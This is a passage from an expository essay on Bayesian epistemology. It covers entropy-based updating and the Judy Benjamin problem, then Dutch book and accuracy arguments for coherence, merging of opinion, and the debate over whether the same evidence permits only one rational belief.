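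Counting gives another reason to accept the answer. In 100 throws, we could get an average of 4.5 from fifty 4s and fifty 5s. We could also get it from 5 ones, 8 twos, 12 threes, 17 fours, 23 fives and 35 sixes, which is close to the table. The second set of results can occur in more than 10³⁶ times as many orders as the first. When the number of throws is large, nearly all sequences that average 4.5 have frequencies close to those in the table, so we should expect such frequencies if every sequence was equally likely to begin with. Caticha regards this as a valuable check but not a full justification, because he also wants to apply the method to events that happen only once.

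Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, warns against applying the method to whatever average happens to be available. The average of a few throws can differ a lot from the long-run average that the calculation requires. Someone who has recorded the throws could also average their squares or cubes, and using those averages instead would give different probabilities. We therefore need a reason to think that the average number of spots is the relevant quantity before we rely on the answer. Caticha says that if we know the long-run average but not whether it is relevant, the method gives the best available prediction, with no guarantee that it will be a good one.

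### Why ignorance does not supply a prior

The die calculation began with equal probabilities for the six faces. This seems reasonable for a die, but for a continuous quantity it isn't clear what "equal" means. Suppose a pump delivers between 50 and 100 litres an hour, and we know nothing else about it. If we spread our belief evenly over the flow rates, the probability that it delivers more than 75 litres an hour is 1/2. But we could also describe the pump by how long it takes to fill a 100-litre tank, which is between 60 and 120 minutes. A rate above 75 litres an hour means a time under 80 minutes, and if we spread our belief evenly over the times, the probability of that is 1/3.

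We can't use relative entropy to decide which prior is right. Coordinate invariance guarantees only that we reach the same posterior in either description if we start with the same prior and translate it correctly. "Maximum entropy" often refers to a version of the method with no explicit prior, but Caticha points out that this version has a uniform prior built into it. Jaynes had hoped to turn information directly into probabilities with no subjective starting point. Caticha thinks this is impossible in general and claims objectivity only for the way beliefs change.

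Even with a finite list of possibilities, a description of ignorance can easily contain a hidden assumption. If we know nothing about a three-sided die numbered 1 to 3, each face should get probability 1/3. But suppose we reason that the die must have some average roll, find the relative-entropy answer for each possible average, and blend these answers. The middle face gets 1/3 when the average is exactly 2, and less for every other average. The blend therefore gives it less than 1/3, and we seem to have learned from pure ignorance that the die is biased. Caticha replies that treating the average as the relevant quantity already assumes something about the die. If a different face were numbered 2, the same reasoning would show a bias against that face instead.

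### The Judy Benjamin problem

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised the best-known challenge to the method in 1981. Grove and Halpern (2013) examine it in detail in *Probability Update*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier on the Blue side in a war game, is lost. The land is half Blue territory and half Red, and each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Then her own headquarters radios that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its Headquarters Company area. How likely should she now think it is that she is in Blue territory?

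Van Fraassen put the question to seminars and conference audiences, and people overwhelmingly answered that her probability of being in Blue territory should stay at 1/2. The message seems to be only about where she would be if she were in Red territory. But minimising relative entropy raises the probability of Blue to about 0.533.

The message requires Judy to change the split within Red from 1/2 and 1/2 to 3/4 and 1/4. Using natural logarithms, the relative entropy between these two splits is

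¾ log(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log(¼ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.131

This change counts only in proportion to how likely she thinks Red is. If r is her new probability for Red, the total distance from her prior is

r log(r ÷ ½) + (1 − r) log((1 − r) ÷ ½) + 0.131r

The first two terms are smallest when r is 1/2, but the third gets smaller as r falls. The total is lowest when the odds of Blue to Red are e^0.131 to 1, or about 1.14 to 1. Blue then has probability 0.533, Red's headquarters area 0.351 and its Second Company area 0.117. This answer is only slightly closer to Judy's prior than keeping Blue at 1/2 would be, at a distance of 0.0633 compared with 0.0654.

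Locality doesn't prevent this result. It keeps the two Blue areas equally likely relative to each other, but it doesn't fix the total for Blue. The same calculation for other odds gives:

| Odds for the headquarters area, if in Red | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.500 |
| 3:1 | 0.533 |
| 9:1 | 0.591 |
| 99:1 | 0.654 |
| 1:0 | 0.667 |

Odds that favour the Second Company area give the same figures, so every ratio except 1:1 makes Blue more likely. Van Fraassen joked that the thought of the enemy's headquarters might be causing Judy "to indulge in wishful thinking". Grove and Halpern ask what she should do if she knows that a message of this kind is coming, with a ratio other than 1:1, but doesn't know which ratio. Any such message will raise her probability for Blue, so it seems that she should raise it before the message arrives, which can't be right.

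The last row of the table is a problem for the popular answer. Odds of 1:0 seem to mean that Judy is definitely not in Red's Second Company area. That leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so ordinary conditioning gives 2/3. Anyone who keeps Blue at 1/2 for every other ratio must jump to 2/3 when the odds become certain, even though 1,000,000:1 is hardly different from certainty. Relative entropy raises the probability of Blue gradually to 2/3 as the odds increase. Van Fraassen, who credits Peter Williams with this observation, took it as a decisive objection to the popular answer. In later papers he endorsed relative entropy, along with a family of similar rules.

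### Conditioning in a larger space

Grove and Halpern defend the popular answer. They think it is more natural to treat the message as a true report of what headquarters believes, and a mistake to treat it as an order to Judy to adopt certain odds. Judy can condition on this report in the ordinary way, as long as her possibilities include the different beliefs headquarters might have.

The Monty Hall puzzle shows why it can matter whether an agent's set of possibilities includes how the evidence was produced. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door and reveals a goat. Suppose he always does this, and picks at random when both of the other doors hide goats. Then the probability that the car is behind the other closed door is 2/3. If the contestant considers only where the car might be, the two closed doors seem equally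 likely. She has to condition on what the host did, which includes considering what he would have done if the car had been somewhere else.

In Grove and Halpern's model, headquarters has some probability distribution over the four areas, and Judy initially spreads her belief evenly over all such distributions. Headquarters would always have sent a message of the same form, with whatever ratio matched its beliefs. Judy trusts headquarters, so her probability for each area is the average of the probabilities she thinks headquarters might assign to it. Grove and Halpern prove that, in this model, the ratio within Red is independent of how likely headquarters thinks Blue is. Judy therefore learns nothing about Blue from the ratio, and her probability for Blue stays at 1/2.

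This holds even for odds of 1:0, which they interpret as headquarters being almost certain about where in Red Judy would be. She should respond differently to a direct report that she isn't in Red's Second Company area, even though it sounds similar. That report would be true in both Blue areas but in only one of the Red ones, so it would favour Blue.

The model needs several assumptions that aren't in the story. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that spreading belief evenly over possible distributions has the same difficulty as the pump, since what counts as even depends on which quantities Judy uses to describe them. But any prior that makes the ratio independent of Blue gives the same result, provided Judy starts at 1/2. The assumption about what else headquarters might have said matters more. If headquarters would mention Red territory only when it thought she was probably there, the message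 should make her less confident that she is in Blue. Grove and Halpern conclude that there is probably no satisfactory mechanical rule for all such cases. An agent has to think about where its information came from, and if it can't work this out, it may not understand the information well enough to update on it.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern report a stronger result by Teddy Seidenfeld, that under very weak conditions no larger set of possibilities can make conditioning agree with relative entropy on messages like Judy's. They prove something similar for simpler messages that give the probabilities of two overlapping events. They also find that in many situations an agent does better, in a precise sense, to ignore such information than to apply the standard rules to it. But they note that relative entropy almost agrees with conditioning when the information is an average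 over many trials. This supports Jaynes's answer about the die, but not the use of relative entropy in Judy's case.

### How defenders of entropy reply

Caticha mentions van Fraassen's problem only in a footnote, where he says his arguments can handle the paradox but doesn't work through it. His general reply to such paradoxes is that people have misdescribed the information. In the lectures, he explains that the method allows every distribution that satisfies a constraint. If Judy knows the ratio and also knows that the message has no bearing on whether she is in Blue territory, she can add a second constraint, that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. Relative entropy then gives 1/4 for each Blue area, 3/8 for Red's headquarters area and 1/8 for its Second Company area, which is the popular answer. A defender can say that if she knows only the ratio, 0.533 for Blue is the best she can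 do.

This makes the method compatible with either answer, but Judy must decide whether the message bears on Blue before she can use it, and the method doesn't help her decide. This brings Caticha close to Grove and Halpern's conclusion. It also raises another difficulty for his argument from ignorance, since someone who knows little may be unable to say which constraints describe their information.

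Caticha also holds that the method doesn't completely rule out distributions other than the best one. When the maximum isn't sharp, he recommends averaging over all the distributions that satisfy the constraint, with weights proportional to the exponential of S. The popular answer to Judy's problem, 1/2, then gets about 99.8% as much weight as the favoured answer, 0.533, so the method favours 0.533 only very weakly. But this doesn't show that the popular answer is right, because the average also includes many other distributions and need not equal 1/2.

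Caticha's strongest evidence comes from physics. For a gas in thermal equilibrium, maximising entropy subject to a constraint on average energy gives the probabilities that physicists use successfully. Physicists have good reason to think that average energy is the relevant quantity, even when they don't know its value. Judy has no comparable theory of how her headquarters chooses what to say.

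## The view that coherence is all that rational agents must share

Caticha wants one rule for changing beliefs, but he admits that an agent can't derive its first beliefs from ignorance. Subjective Bayesians accept this and leave the prior up to the agent. They require only that a rational agent's degrees of belief be coherent and change in an orderly way when evidence arrives, usually by conditionalization. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the foundations of this view in 1926, and the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage later developed it into a general theory of probability.

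Ramsey was responding to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that probability measures a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, so that anyone with the same evidence ought to believe the conclusion to the same degree. Ramsey objected that he could find no such relations (de Canson 2025, *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*). The premises of a valid deduction already contain its conclusion, but Ramsey thought it absurd that evidence could partly contain a prediction. Logic determines which conclusions are consistent with a person's premises, not which premises to accept, and Ramsey thought the rules of probability did the same for partial beliefs.

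Savage (1972) calls this the personalistic view in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. It holds that a probability measures how confident a particular person is, and that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. Savage suspected that decisions involve something besides taste "about which, like taste itself, there is no disputing". He admitted he had no strong argument for this, but he thought that until someone shows that reasoning can bring about complete agreement, people should be ready to find that it can't.

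An even spread of belief isn't a neutral starting point, as the example of the pump's flow rate and filling time showed. De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, counts it as an opinion like any other.

### The betting argument

If coherence is the main thing rationality requires, subjectivists need a good reason to require it. Cox's theorem offers one, but subjectivists have more often argued from betting. Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.6 that a pump will fail this year and to degree 0.6 that it won't. She therefore thinks 60 cents is a fair price for each of two bets, one that pays $1 if the pump fails and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one bet pays, so she gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not the pump fails.

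Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If the agent's degrees of belief had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker could have bought both bets from her for 80 cents and collected $1. De Finetti proved that whenever an agent's fair prices break the rules of probability, some finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists if the prices obey the rules. Without the converse the argument would be weak, since coherent agents might also face a guaranteed loss.

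A similar argument supports conditionalization. The engineer from the alarm problem believes in a fault to degree 0.01, and to degree 0.154 given an alarm. Suppose the engineer nevertheless plans to jump to 0.9 if the alarm sounds, and a bookmaker knows this. The bookmaker proposes three bets, each at a price the engineer thinks fair at the time:

- Today the engineer sells, for $15.38, a bet that pays $100 if there is a fault. If the alarm stays silent, the bet is off and the engineer returns the money.
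- Today the engineer also buys, for $4.37, a bet that pays $74.62 if the alarm sounds.
- If the alarm sounds, the engineer buys a bet that pays $100 if there is a fault, for $90.

If the alarm stays silent, the engineer loses $4.37. If it sounds, the two bets on a fault cancel out, and the engineer still loses $4.37. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a similar example in which three wagers cost the agent two cents in every case. The bookmaker can guarantee a loss only by knowing the agent's plan in advance, so the argument counts against planning to break the rule, but not obviously against someone who changes their mind without planning to.

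An agent can avoid all these losses by refusing to bet. Even if she bets, losing money is a practical misfortune, whereas the argument is supposed to show that her beliefs are faulty. If someone offered a large prize for believing that the Earth is flat, the belief would be profitable without being reasonable. Ramsey mentioned the threat of a Dutch book only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports considerable debate about what he meant to show by it.

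Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) treats incoherent credences as a kind of inconsistency, which the betting losses only reveal. It is irrational to believe that it will rain while disbelieving that it will rain or snow. Christensen suggests that it is irrational in much the same way to be more confident of rain than of rain or snow. On this reading, an agent with credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation has made a mistake even if she never meets a bookmaker. She values a pair of $1 bets, one on each, at $1.20 in total, although logic alone shows that the pair is worth $1.

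This is a better argument, but it assumes that if two bets are fair separately, they are also fair as a pair. The agent might be willing to pay 60 cents for either bet but not to buy both. Adding up the values of bets on incompatible claims is very close to adding up degrees of belief, which is the rule the argument is supposed to persuade her to accept. The argument also assumes that she would buy and sell at the same price. A follower of Shafer who has zero belief that there is life around Sirius, and zero belief that there isn't, would pay nothing for either bet and wouldn't sell either for less than $1. No bookmaker can make money from this person. So the betting argument works against people who already accept a single price for each claim, which Shafer's followers don't.

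### The accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proposed an argument for coherence that does not involve money, which Richard Pettigrew and others have developed. It assumes that beliefs should be accurate. The most accurate degree of belief is 1 in a true claim and 0 in a false one. One way to measure inaccuracy is to take the difference between an agent's degree of belief in each claim and this ideal, square it, and add up the results.

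Suppose the pump fails. The agent who believes to degree 0.6 that it will fail, and to degree 0.6 that it won't, is 0.4 away from the truth on the first claim and 0.6 away on the second. Her penalty is the sum of the squared distances, 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If the pump doesn't fail, the two distances swap and the penalty is the same. Had she believed each claim to degree 0.5, her penalty would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. She can therefore work out, without learning anything about the pump, that this second pair of beliefs is closer to the truth than her own.

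The general theorem covers every measure of inaccuracy that is continuous and "strictly proper". A measure is strictly proper if a coherent agent who uses it always expects her own degrees of belief to be more accurate than any others. Under any such measure, for every incoherent set of beliefs there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the world turns out. Any alternative to a coherent set is less accurate than that set in at least one possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) traces the mathematics to de Finetti and Savage, who proved early versions.

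Squared error is strictly proper. If an agent's degree of belief in a claim is 0.7, she expects a belief of x to have an error of 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which is lowest when x is 0.7. If we add up the distances without squaring them, believing both claims about the pump to degree 0.6 gives a total error of 1, and so does believing both to degree 0.5, so the argument against the incoherent agent no longer works.

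With three possibilities, simple distance even favours incoherence. Suppose exactly one of the pump, the motor and the sensor has failed, and an engineer has a degree of belief of 1/3 in each failure. The engineer's total distance from the truth is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. A colleague who knows that one part has failed, but has a degree of belief of 0 in each failure, has a total distance of 1, whichever part failed.

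The argument therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure, and a critic can ask whether strict propriety begs the question. Under a strictly proper measure, anyone with coherent beliefs expects them to do better than any others, but the same need not hold for incoherent beliefs. Joyce replied in 2009 that every coherent set of beliefs is the only rational response to some possible evidence. If a measure made an agent with that evidence expect other beliefs to do just as well, she could rationally switch to them without learning anything new, so her original beliefs would not be the only rational response. Alan Hájek has criticised this reply and Pettigrew has defended it.

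Joyce's reply isn't plainly circular, because it assumes only that coherent beliefs are sometimes right, not that incoherent ones are always wrong. But this premise is awkward for a subjectivist, who thinks that people with the same evidence may rationally differ and so has to explain how evidence can sometimes leave only one option. Perhaps it can when the agent knows the objective chances, but then coherence is no longer the only requirement.

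Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson also raise an objection based on known chances. Suppose an agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and she believes in heads to degree 0.7 and in tails to degree 0.6. If accuracy is measured by squared error, every pair of beliefs that is sure to be more accurate than hers changes the 0.7, so she can guarantee an improvement only by ignoring what she knows about heads. A defender can answer that chances themselves obey the rules of probability. If the chance of heads is 0.7, the chance of tails is 0.3, so her 0.6 already conflicted with the evidence.

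Jennifer Carr has raised a stranger difficulty. An agent who believes both claims about the pump to degree 0.5 has a total penalty of 0.50, but an agent who believes the first to degree 0.5 and has no opinion on the second has a penalty of only 0.25. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them doesn't help much, since someone whose only belief is certainty in a logical truth has an average penalty of zero. The accuracy argument therefore works only for comparing beliefs about a fixed list of questions, and it gives no reason to hold opinions on anything.

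Accuracy also supports conditionalization. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that an agent who is about to receive evidence expects to be most accurate if she plans to conditionalize on it. Under the engineer's prior, given an alarm, a credence of 15.4% in a fault has an expected squared error of 0.13, while a credence of 90% has an expected squared error of 0.69. Because the proof uses the agent's own prior to judge the plan, an agent with a bad prior will approve of bad conclusions.

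### How people who start apart can come to agree

If priors are personal, it may seem surprising that scientists agree about so much. In a later lecture, Savage described inference as roughly how we find things out and how people often come to hold "practically identical opinions" in the light of evidence.

This happens because evidence can outweigh the differences between priors. The two engineers who began at 1% and 5% were at about 15% and 49% after one alarm. Each further independent alarm multiplies both engineers' odds by 18, so after four alarms in total they are at 99.9% and 99.98%. The second engineer's odds are still about five times the first's, as they were at the start, but this hardly matters once both are nearly certain.

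Savage proved a general result. Suppose a person considers several hypotheses, gives none of them zero probability, and makes repeated observations that are independent given each hypothesis. If the hypotheses predict different patterns of observations, the person should be almost certain, before observing anything, that they will become highly convinced of the true one.

Scientists often want to estimate an unknown probability, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. Subjectivists have to explain what is being estimated, because a probability that measures one's own confidence can't be unknown to oneself. De Finetti considered an agent who thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant, so that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads are equally probable. He proved that, if this holds for sequences of every length, the agent's beliefs about the tosses are exactly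 those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and spreads belief over its possible values. The subjectivist can then treat talk of an unknown chance as shorthand for such beliefs.

A Beta prior is a simple way to spread belief over those values. Someone with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior believes to degree *a*/(*a* + *b*) that the next toss will land heads. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, this becomes (*a* + *h*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), as if the person had begun with *a* imaginary heads and *b* imaginary tails. Ada has a Beta(1, 1) prior, which spreads her belief evenly. Ben has a Beta(10, 2) prior and strongly expects heads. Cora expects heads just as strongly as Ben, but her prior is Beta(1000, 200), so each toss changes her expectation much less. They watch the same coin, and half the tosses land heads.

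| Tosses seen | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.831 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.536 | 0.808 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.682 |

After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, Ada and Ben agree for nearly all practical purposes. Ada's forecast for the next toss is the same as before, but she has learned something too. She began 10% sure that the coin's chance of heads was between 0.45 and 0.55, and is now more than 99% sure.

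In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem, which doesn't require the observations to be independent or their order to be irrelevant. Suppose two agents conditionalize on the same endless stream of evidence, and each gives some positive probability to everything that the other does. Then each is certain in advance that their forecasts of all later evidence will eventually become as close as we like. Philosophers call this the merging of opinion. The theorem also has a one-sided version. If Ada gives positive probability to everything that Ben does, but not vice versa, Ben is still certain that her forecasts will approach his. Sterkenburg (2026) uses this version in a study of prediction, *Solomonoff Induction*.

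De Finetti concluded from such results that it is often easy to find a decision rule that many people with conflicting priors will accept, because their differences shrink as experience grows. He suggested that the methods other statisticians considered free of opinion were better understood as working for a wide range of opinions.

### What merging requires

The theorem applies only to agents who give nonzero probability to each other's possibilities. Suppose Dora is certain that the coin's chance of heads is exactly 5/6. Like Ben, she begins with a probability of 0.833 for heads, but no number of tosses will change hers. Savage notes that no evidence can make someone believe a hypothesis to which they gave zero probability. Ada gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 5/6, and Dora gives zero to every other frequency, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, even though both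 are coherent.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement can take. Cora will eventually agree with Ada and Ben, but after 1,000 tosses she is still at 0.682, and a prior based on more imaginary tosses could have delayed her agreement for as long as we like. Scientists have to decide what to believe after a limited number of experiments. If they usually agree by then, it must be partly because their priors were not too resistant to evidence or too far apart. Subjectivists treat this as a fortunate fact about scientists, not as a requirement of rationality.

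People must also read the evidence in the same way. Suppose Ada and Eve both begin with their belief spread evenly over the coin's possible chances of heads, but they never see the coin and learn of each toss from an assistant. Ada thinks the assistant is honest, while Eve thinks he reports the opposite of every result. After he reports 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, both are 70% confident that his next report will be heads. But Ada thinks the coin's chance of heads is probably about 0.7, while Eve thinks it is probably about 0.3. It wouldn't help much if each gave the other a 1% chance of being right about the assistant, because the reports fit both theories equally well and would never change that 1%.

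Finally, Ada and Ben are each certain, according to their own priors, that they will come to agree. Their certainty is not an independent guarantee that they will, or that they will be right.

### Coherent absurdities

A coherent agent can believe ridiculous things. Suppose an engineer, with no evidence, is 99% sure that a machine will run perfectly for 1,000 days and break down on day 1,001. He puts 99% of the remaining probability on a breakdown on day 1,002, 99% of what then remains on day 1,003, and so on. When the machine runs perfectly for 1,000 days, conditionalization leaves these probabilities unchanged, because all his hypotheses implied that it would. He is still 99% sure that it will break down on day 1,001. When it doesn't, he becomes 99% sure that it will break down on day 1,002. He can continue like this forever while obeying the rules of probability and always conditionalizing.

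He would recover quickly if he had given even one chance in a trillion to the hypothesis that the machine would never break down. Six wrong predictions would bring that hypothesis to even odds, and a seventh would make it about 99% probable. But he could have chosen any starting date for his prophecy, and however long the machine ran smoothly before that date, he would have been no less confident in it. Most people would call him irrational on day 1,000, before he has made a single wrong prediction.

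Many Bayesians respond by adding constraints on priors. One is to give some probability to every serious possibility, which would have helped the engineer after day 1,000 but not before. Another is David Lewis's Principal Principle. Roughly, someone who knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is 76%, and has no better information, should believe to degree 0.76 that it will rain. The accuracy argument extends to this principle. Under certain conditions, if an agent violates it, some other set of beliefs has better expected accuracy according to every chance distribution the agent considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a full defence would also have to explain why chances deserve such deference. Even with that defence, the engineer could obey the principle and keep his prophecy, because he doesn't know the chance of a breakdown. To exclude him, we need a constraint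 on what to expect without such knowledge, and if we add enough constraints, we may be left with only one permissible prior.

Other subjectivists accept that some absurd priors are coherent and deny that philosophy can supply a stricter standard. In *Hume's Problem* (2000), Colin Howson compares inductive reasoning to deduction. A valid argument with ridiculous premises can have a ridiculous conclusion, and this is not a flaw in logic. Howson thinks conditionalization similarly takes priors as premises and yields posteriors as conclusions, and that the reasoning can be sound even though the priors have no absolute justification. On this view, the engineer reasons well from terrible priors. Simon Huttegger likewise holds that the justification of inductive inference is conditional on assumptions. Sterkenburg calls this the Bayesian establishment view, and adds that the assumptions must suit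 some circumstances and not others, so no prior is universal.

De Canson argues that Howson can't separate the reasoning from the starting point in this way. Agents who conditionalize keep as much of their prior as the new evidence allows, and it is hard to see why they should do this if the prior is a mere prejudice. The proof by Greaves and Wallace faces the same problem. It supports adopting the posterior because the posterior's expected accuracy is high, but that expectation is calculated from the prior, so it gives agents a reason to adopt the posterior only if the prior has some credibility.

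De Canson argues that a subjectivist can't escape by reading the rule more weakly, as a ban on combining a certain prior with the wrong posterior. Such a ban doesn't tell the agent which posterior to adopt, and Howson needs a rule of inference that does. Howson may be less committed to conditionalization than De Canson's criticism requires, since Sterkenburg notes that he did not regard it as a core principle of Bayesianism. The criticism applies more directly to Huttegger, who does regard it as one.

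De Canson concludes that subjectivists must either justify their priors or give up conditionalization as the logic of induction. Ramsey had already taken the second option. He thought consistency was "obviously not enough", because we also want our beliefs to fit the facts. He proposed to judge habits of reasoning by how often they lead to true beliefs. The engineer's habit is bad by that test, however coherent he is.

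A subjectivist could reply that people do endorse their priors, in the ordinary sense of believing them, even if they can't prove them to anyone else. This would give each person a reason to conditionalize, but the engineer would have the same reason, since he believes his prior too. In *Why Subjectivism?*, de Canson is more sympathetic to the position and argues that the dispute is about what rationality is rather than which norms are true. The engineer may count as rational if that means proceeding well from wherever one happens to be. But if it means responding correctly to the evidence, as most of his critics assume, then he doesn't, and coherence can't be the whole standard.

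## Whether the same evidence permits only one rational belief

Two jurors, Ruth and Tom, hear the same trial. Before it starts, Ruth believes to degree 0.50 that the defendant is guilty, and Tom believes it to degree 0.05. They agree that the evidence is ten times as likely if he is guilty as if he isn't. Ruth's odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, so she ends at 0.91. Tom's rise from 1:19 to 10:19, so he ends at 0.34. They have correctly applied the same rule to the same evidence, yet she thinks the defendant is very probably guilty and he thinks the defendant is probably innocent. Can both of them be rational?

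Subjective Bayesians let each agent choose any coherent prior, so they think people with the same evidence can rationally hold different beliefs. Other philosophers accept the uniqueness thesis, that a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude to any proposition. Denying this thesis is called permissivism. A permissivist needn't accept every coherent prior as rational, but must hold that some evidence permits more than one rational response. "Evidence" here means everything a person has to go on, including background knowledge.

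### Versions of the thesis

Richard Feldman introduced the uniqueness thesis, and Roger White's defence of it in 2005 prompted much of the later debate. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, point out that Feldman and White defined it differently. Feldman's thesis is that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to each proposition, while White's is that a person with that evidence can rationally hold only one. Suppose the trial evidence supports guilt to degree 0.7 exactly. No juror could work this out that precisely, so we might call a juror rational at 0.68 or 0.72. Feldman's thesis could then be true and White's false.

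An ideal agent can handle decimals, so this kind of leeway doesn't affect the ideal standard. In *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, Ross (2021) defends uniqueness only for ideal rationality, which means making no mistakes about what one's evidence supports. A juror who trusts an expert witness slightly too much can still be rational to a lesser degree. Titelbaum and Kopec have a more basic objection to uniqueness. They think that, outside deductive logic, there is often no fact about what the evidence supports until we specify a method of reasoning.

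White's wording also implies that some attitude is always rational, but Ross allows for dilemmas in which none is. If such dilemmas exist, evidence doesn't always permit exactly one attitude, but Willard-Kyle (2016) notes in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?* that this doesn't make permissivism true. Saying that evidence permits at most one rational attitude avoids the problem.

It also matters whether the thesis is about one person or several. White once argued that permissivists can't explain why people must respond to new evidence. Suppose another witness gives testimony that is twice as likely if the defendant is guilty. Ruth should move from 0.91 to 0.95. But a juror who had started at one third would now be at 0.91, and a permissivist may well call that juror rational, so why shouldn't Ruth stay at 0.91 too? A subjective Bayesian can answer that, given her own prior, Ruth must move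 to 0.95, whatever other jurors think. On this view, each person has only one rational option, which can differ between people with the same evidence.

Versions of permissivism differ in how much disagreement they allow. Extreme permissivists hold that the same evidence can permit one person to believe a claim and another to believe its negation. Moderate permissivists accept only smaller differences, such as between degrees of belief of 0.6 and 0.7, or between belief and suspended judgment. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* rejects only the extreme view and calls the resulting position moderate uniqueness.

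Whether Ruth and Tom violate moderate uniqueness depends on how degrees of belief relate to belief. If believing something requires a degree of at least 0.9, Ruth believes the defendant is guilty and Tom suspends judgment, which moderate uniqueness allows. But if Tom had started at 0.01, he would have ended at 0.09 and believed the defendant was innocent. Anyone who combines moderate uniqueness with such a threshold must therefore limit how far apart rational priors can be.

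### Why evidence might leave room for disagreement

The philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks it is obvious that reasonable people can disagree about the same evidence. A divided jury, or a dispute among palaeontologists about what killed the dinosaurs, doesn't prove that anyone involved is unreasonable. But real jurors don't have exactly the same evidence. Ross suggests that one juror may have learned outside court that people who behave in a certain way tend to be lying. Ruth and Tom might have started so far apart because they knew different things about how often prosecutors charge innocent people.

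In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) doubts that hidden differences in evidence explain every case. Palaeontologists get most of their relevant evidence from books and papers, which they can share. They have also shopped at different grocery stores, but if that counted as evidence about dinosaurs, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher. Ross replies that the scientists may still have some different evidence, and that if they don't, we can call them all rational without calling them all ideally rational. The examples can't settle the matter, because we can sense that both sides are reasonable without knowing whether both are perfectly reasonable.

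Schoenfield also asks what could make a single answer correct. If uniqueness applies to degrees of belief, there is exactly one right degree of confidence that there are more than 300 elephants for anyone with your evidence, and no general principle of reasoning seems to determine it. Similarly, for full belief, seeing some number of black ravens, perhaps 28, would have to make it rational to believe that all ravens are black when seeing one fewer would not. Carnap looked for principles that would determine such numbers, and Schoenfield judges that he failed. A defender of uniqueness could say that evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but the ends of the range would need explaining too.

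Permissivists face the same difficulty. Forrester (2023) argues in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* that they can't explain why some cases are permissive, or how permissive they are. If a juror's confidence may be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.91, permissivists must explain what rules out 0.33. Subjectivists who require only coherence avoid this demand, but they have to accept that the engineer who was sure his machine would break down on day 1,001 was rational.

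Titelbaum's own reason for rejecting uniqueness is a puzzle about the words we use to describe evidence. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. Let "grue" mean green if someone examines it before the year 2100, and blue otherwise. Every examined emerald is also grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2100 are blue. If the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" instead, some descriptions must be better suited to prediction than others. We can't learn from experience which ones, because we would already need to know that to tell what our experience supports. Titelbaum would rather give up uniqueness than suppose that we know this without evidence, or that we can't tell what our evidence supports. The drawback is that someone who expects blue emeralds may be rational too.

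### The pill argument

White's best-known argument is that permissivism makes reasoning pointless. Suppose the trial evidence permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could study the evidence, or she could take one of two pills at random, knowing that one causes belief in guilt and the other belief in innocence. She would end up with a permitted belief either way.

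If a juror studies the evidence, it doesn't determine which belief she forms, so something else must. White thinks this will be an arbitrary factor with no bearing on the defendant's guilt. He would expect about half of rational jurors to reach each verdict, so only about half would be right. A juror who wants the truth would do just as well by taking the pill. Nobody should convict a defendant because of a pill, so White concludes that a juror can't rationally keep her belief while thinking the opposite belief would be just as rational. Some philosophers, including Stewart Cohen, suggest that permissive cases may exist as long as the people in them don't recognise them as permissive.

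White and Ernest Sosa also argue that evidence can't support both sides. The testimony counts against innocence to the extent that it supports guilt. If the testimony favours guilt, Tom is going against the evidence, and if it favours neither side, both jurors should suspend judgment.

Schoenfield replies that this treats the evidence as a single dial, which can't point in two directions at once. She thinks there are several dials, one for each permissible way of weighing the evidence. Ruth's dial points to guilt and Tom's to innocence, and neither points to both. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* identifies the objectivity of evidential support as the key premise of White's case against extreme permissivism, and Schoenfield's picture is incompatible with that premise.

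### Trusting one's own standards

Schoenfield's answer to the pill argument depends on what she calls epistemic standards, a person's way of getting from evidence to beliefs. A Bayesian can think of them as a prior, including all its conditional probabilities. Several sets of standards may be rational, but people don't regard their own set as just one option among many, because they expect it to produce high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods.

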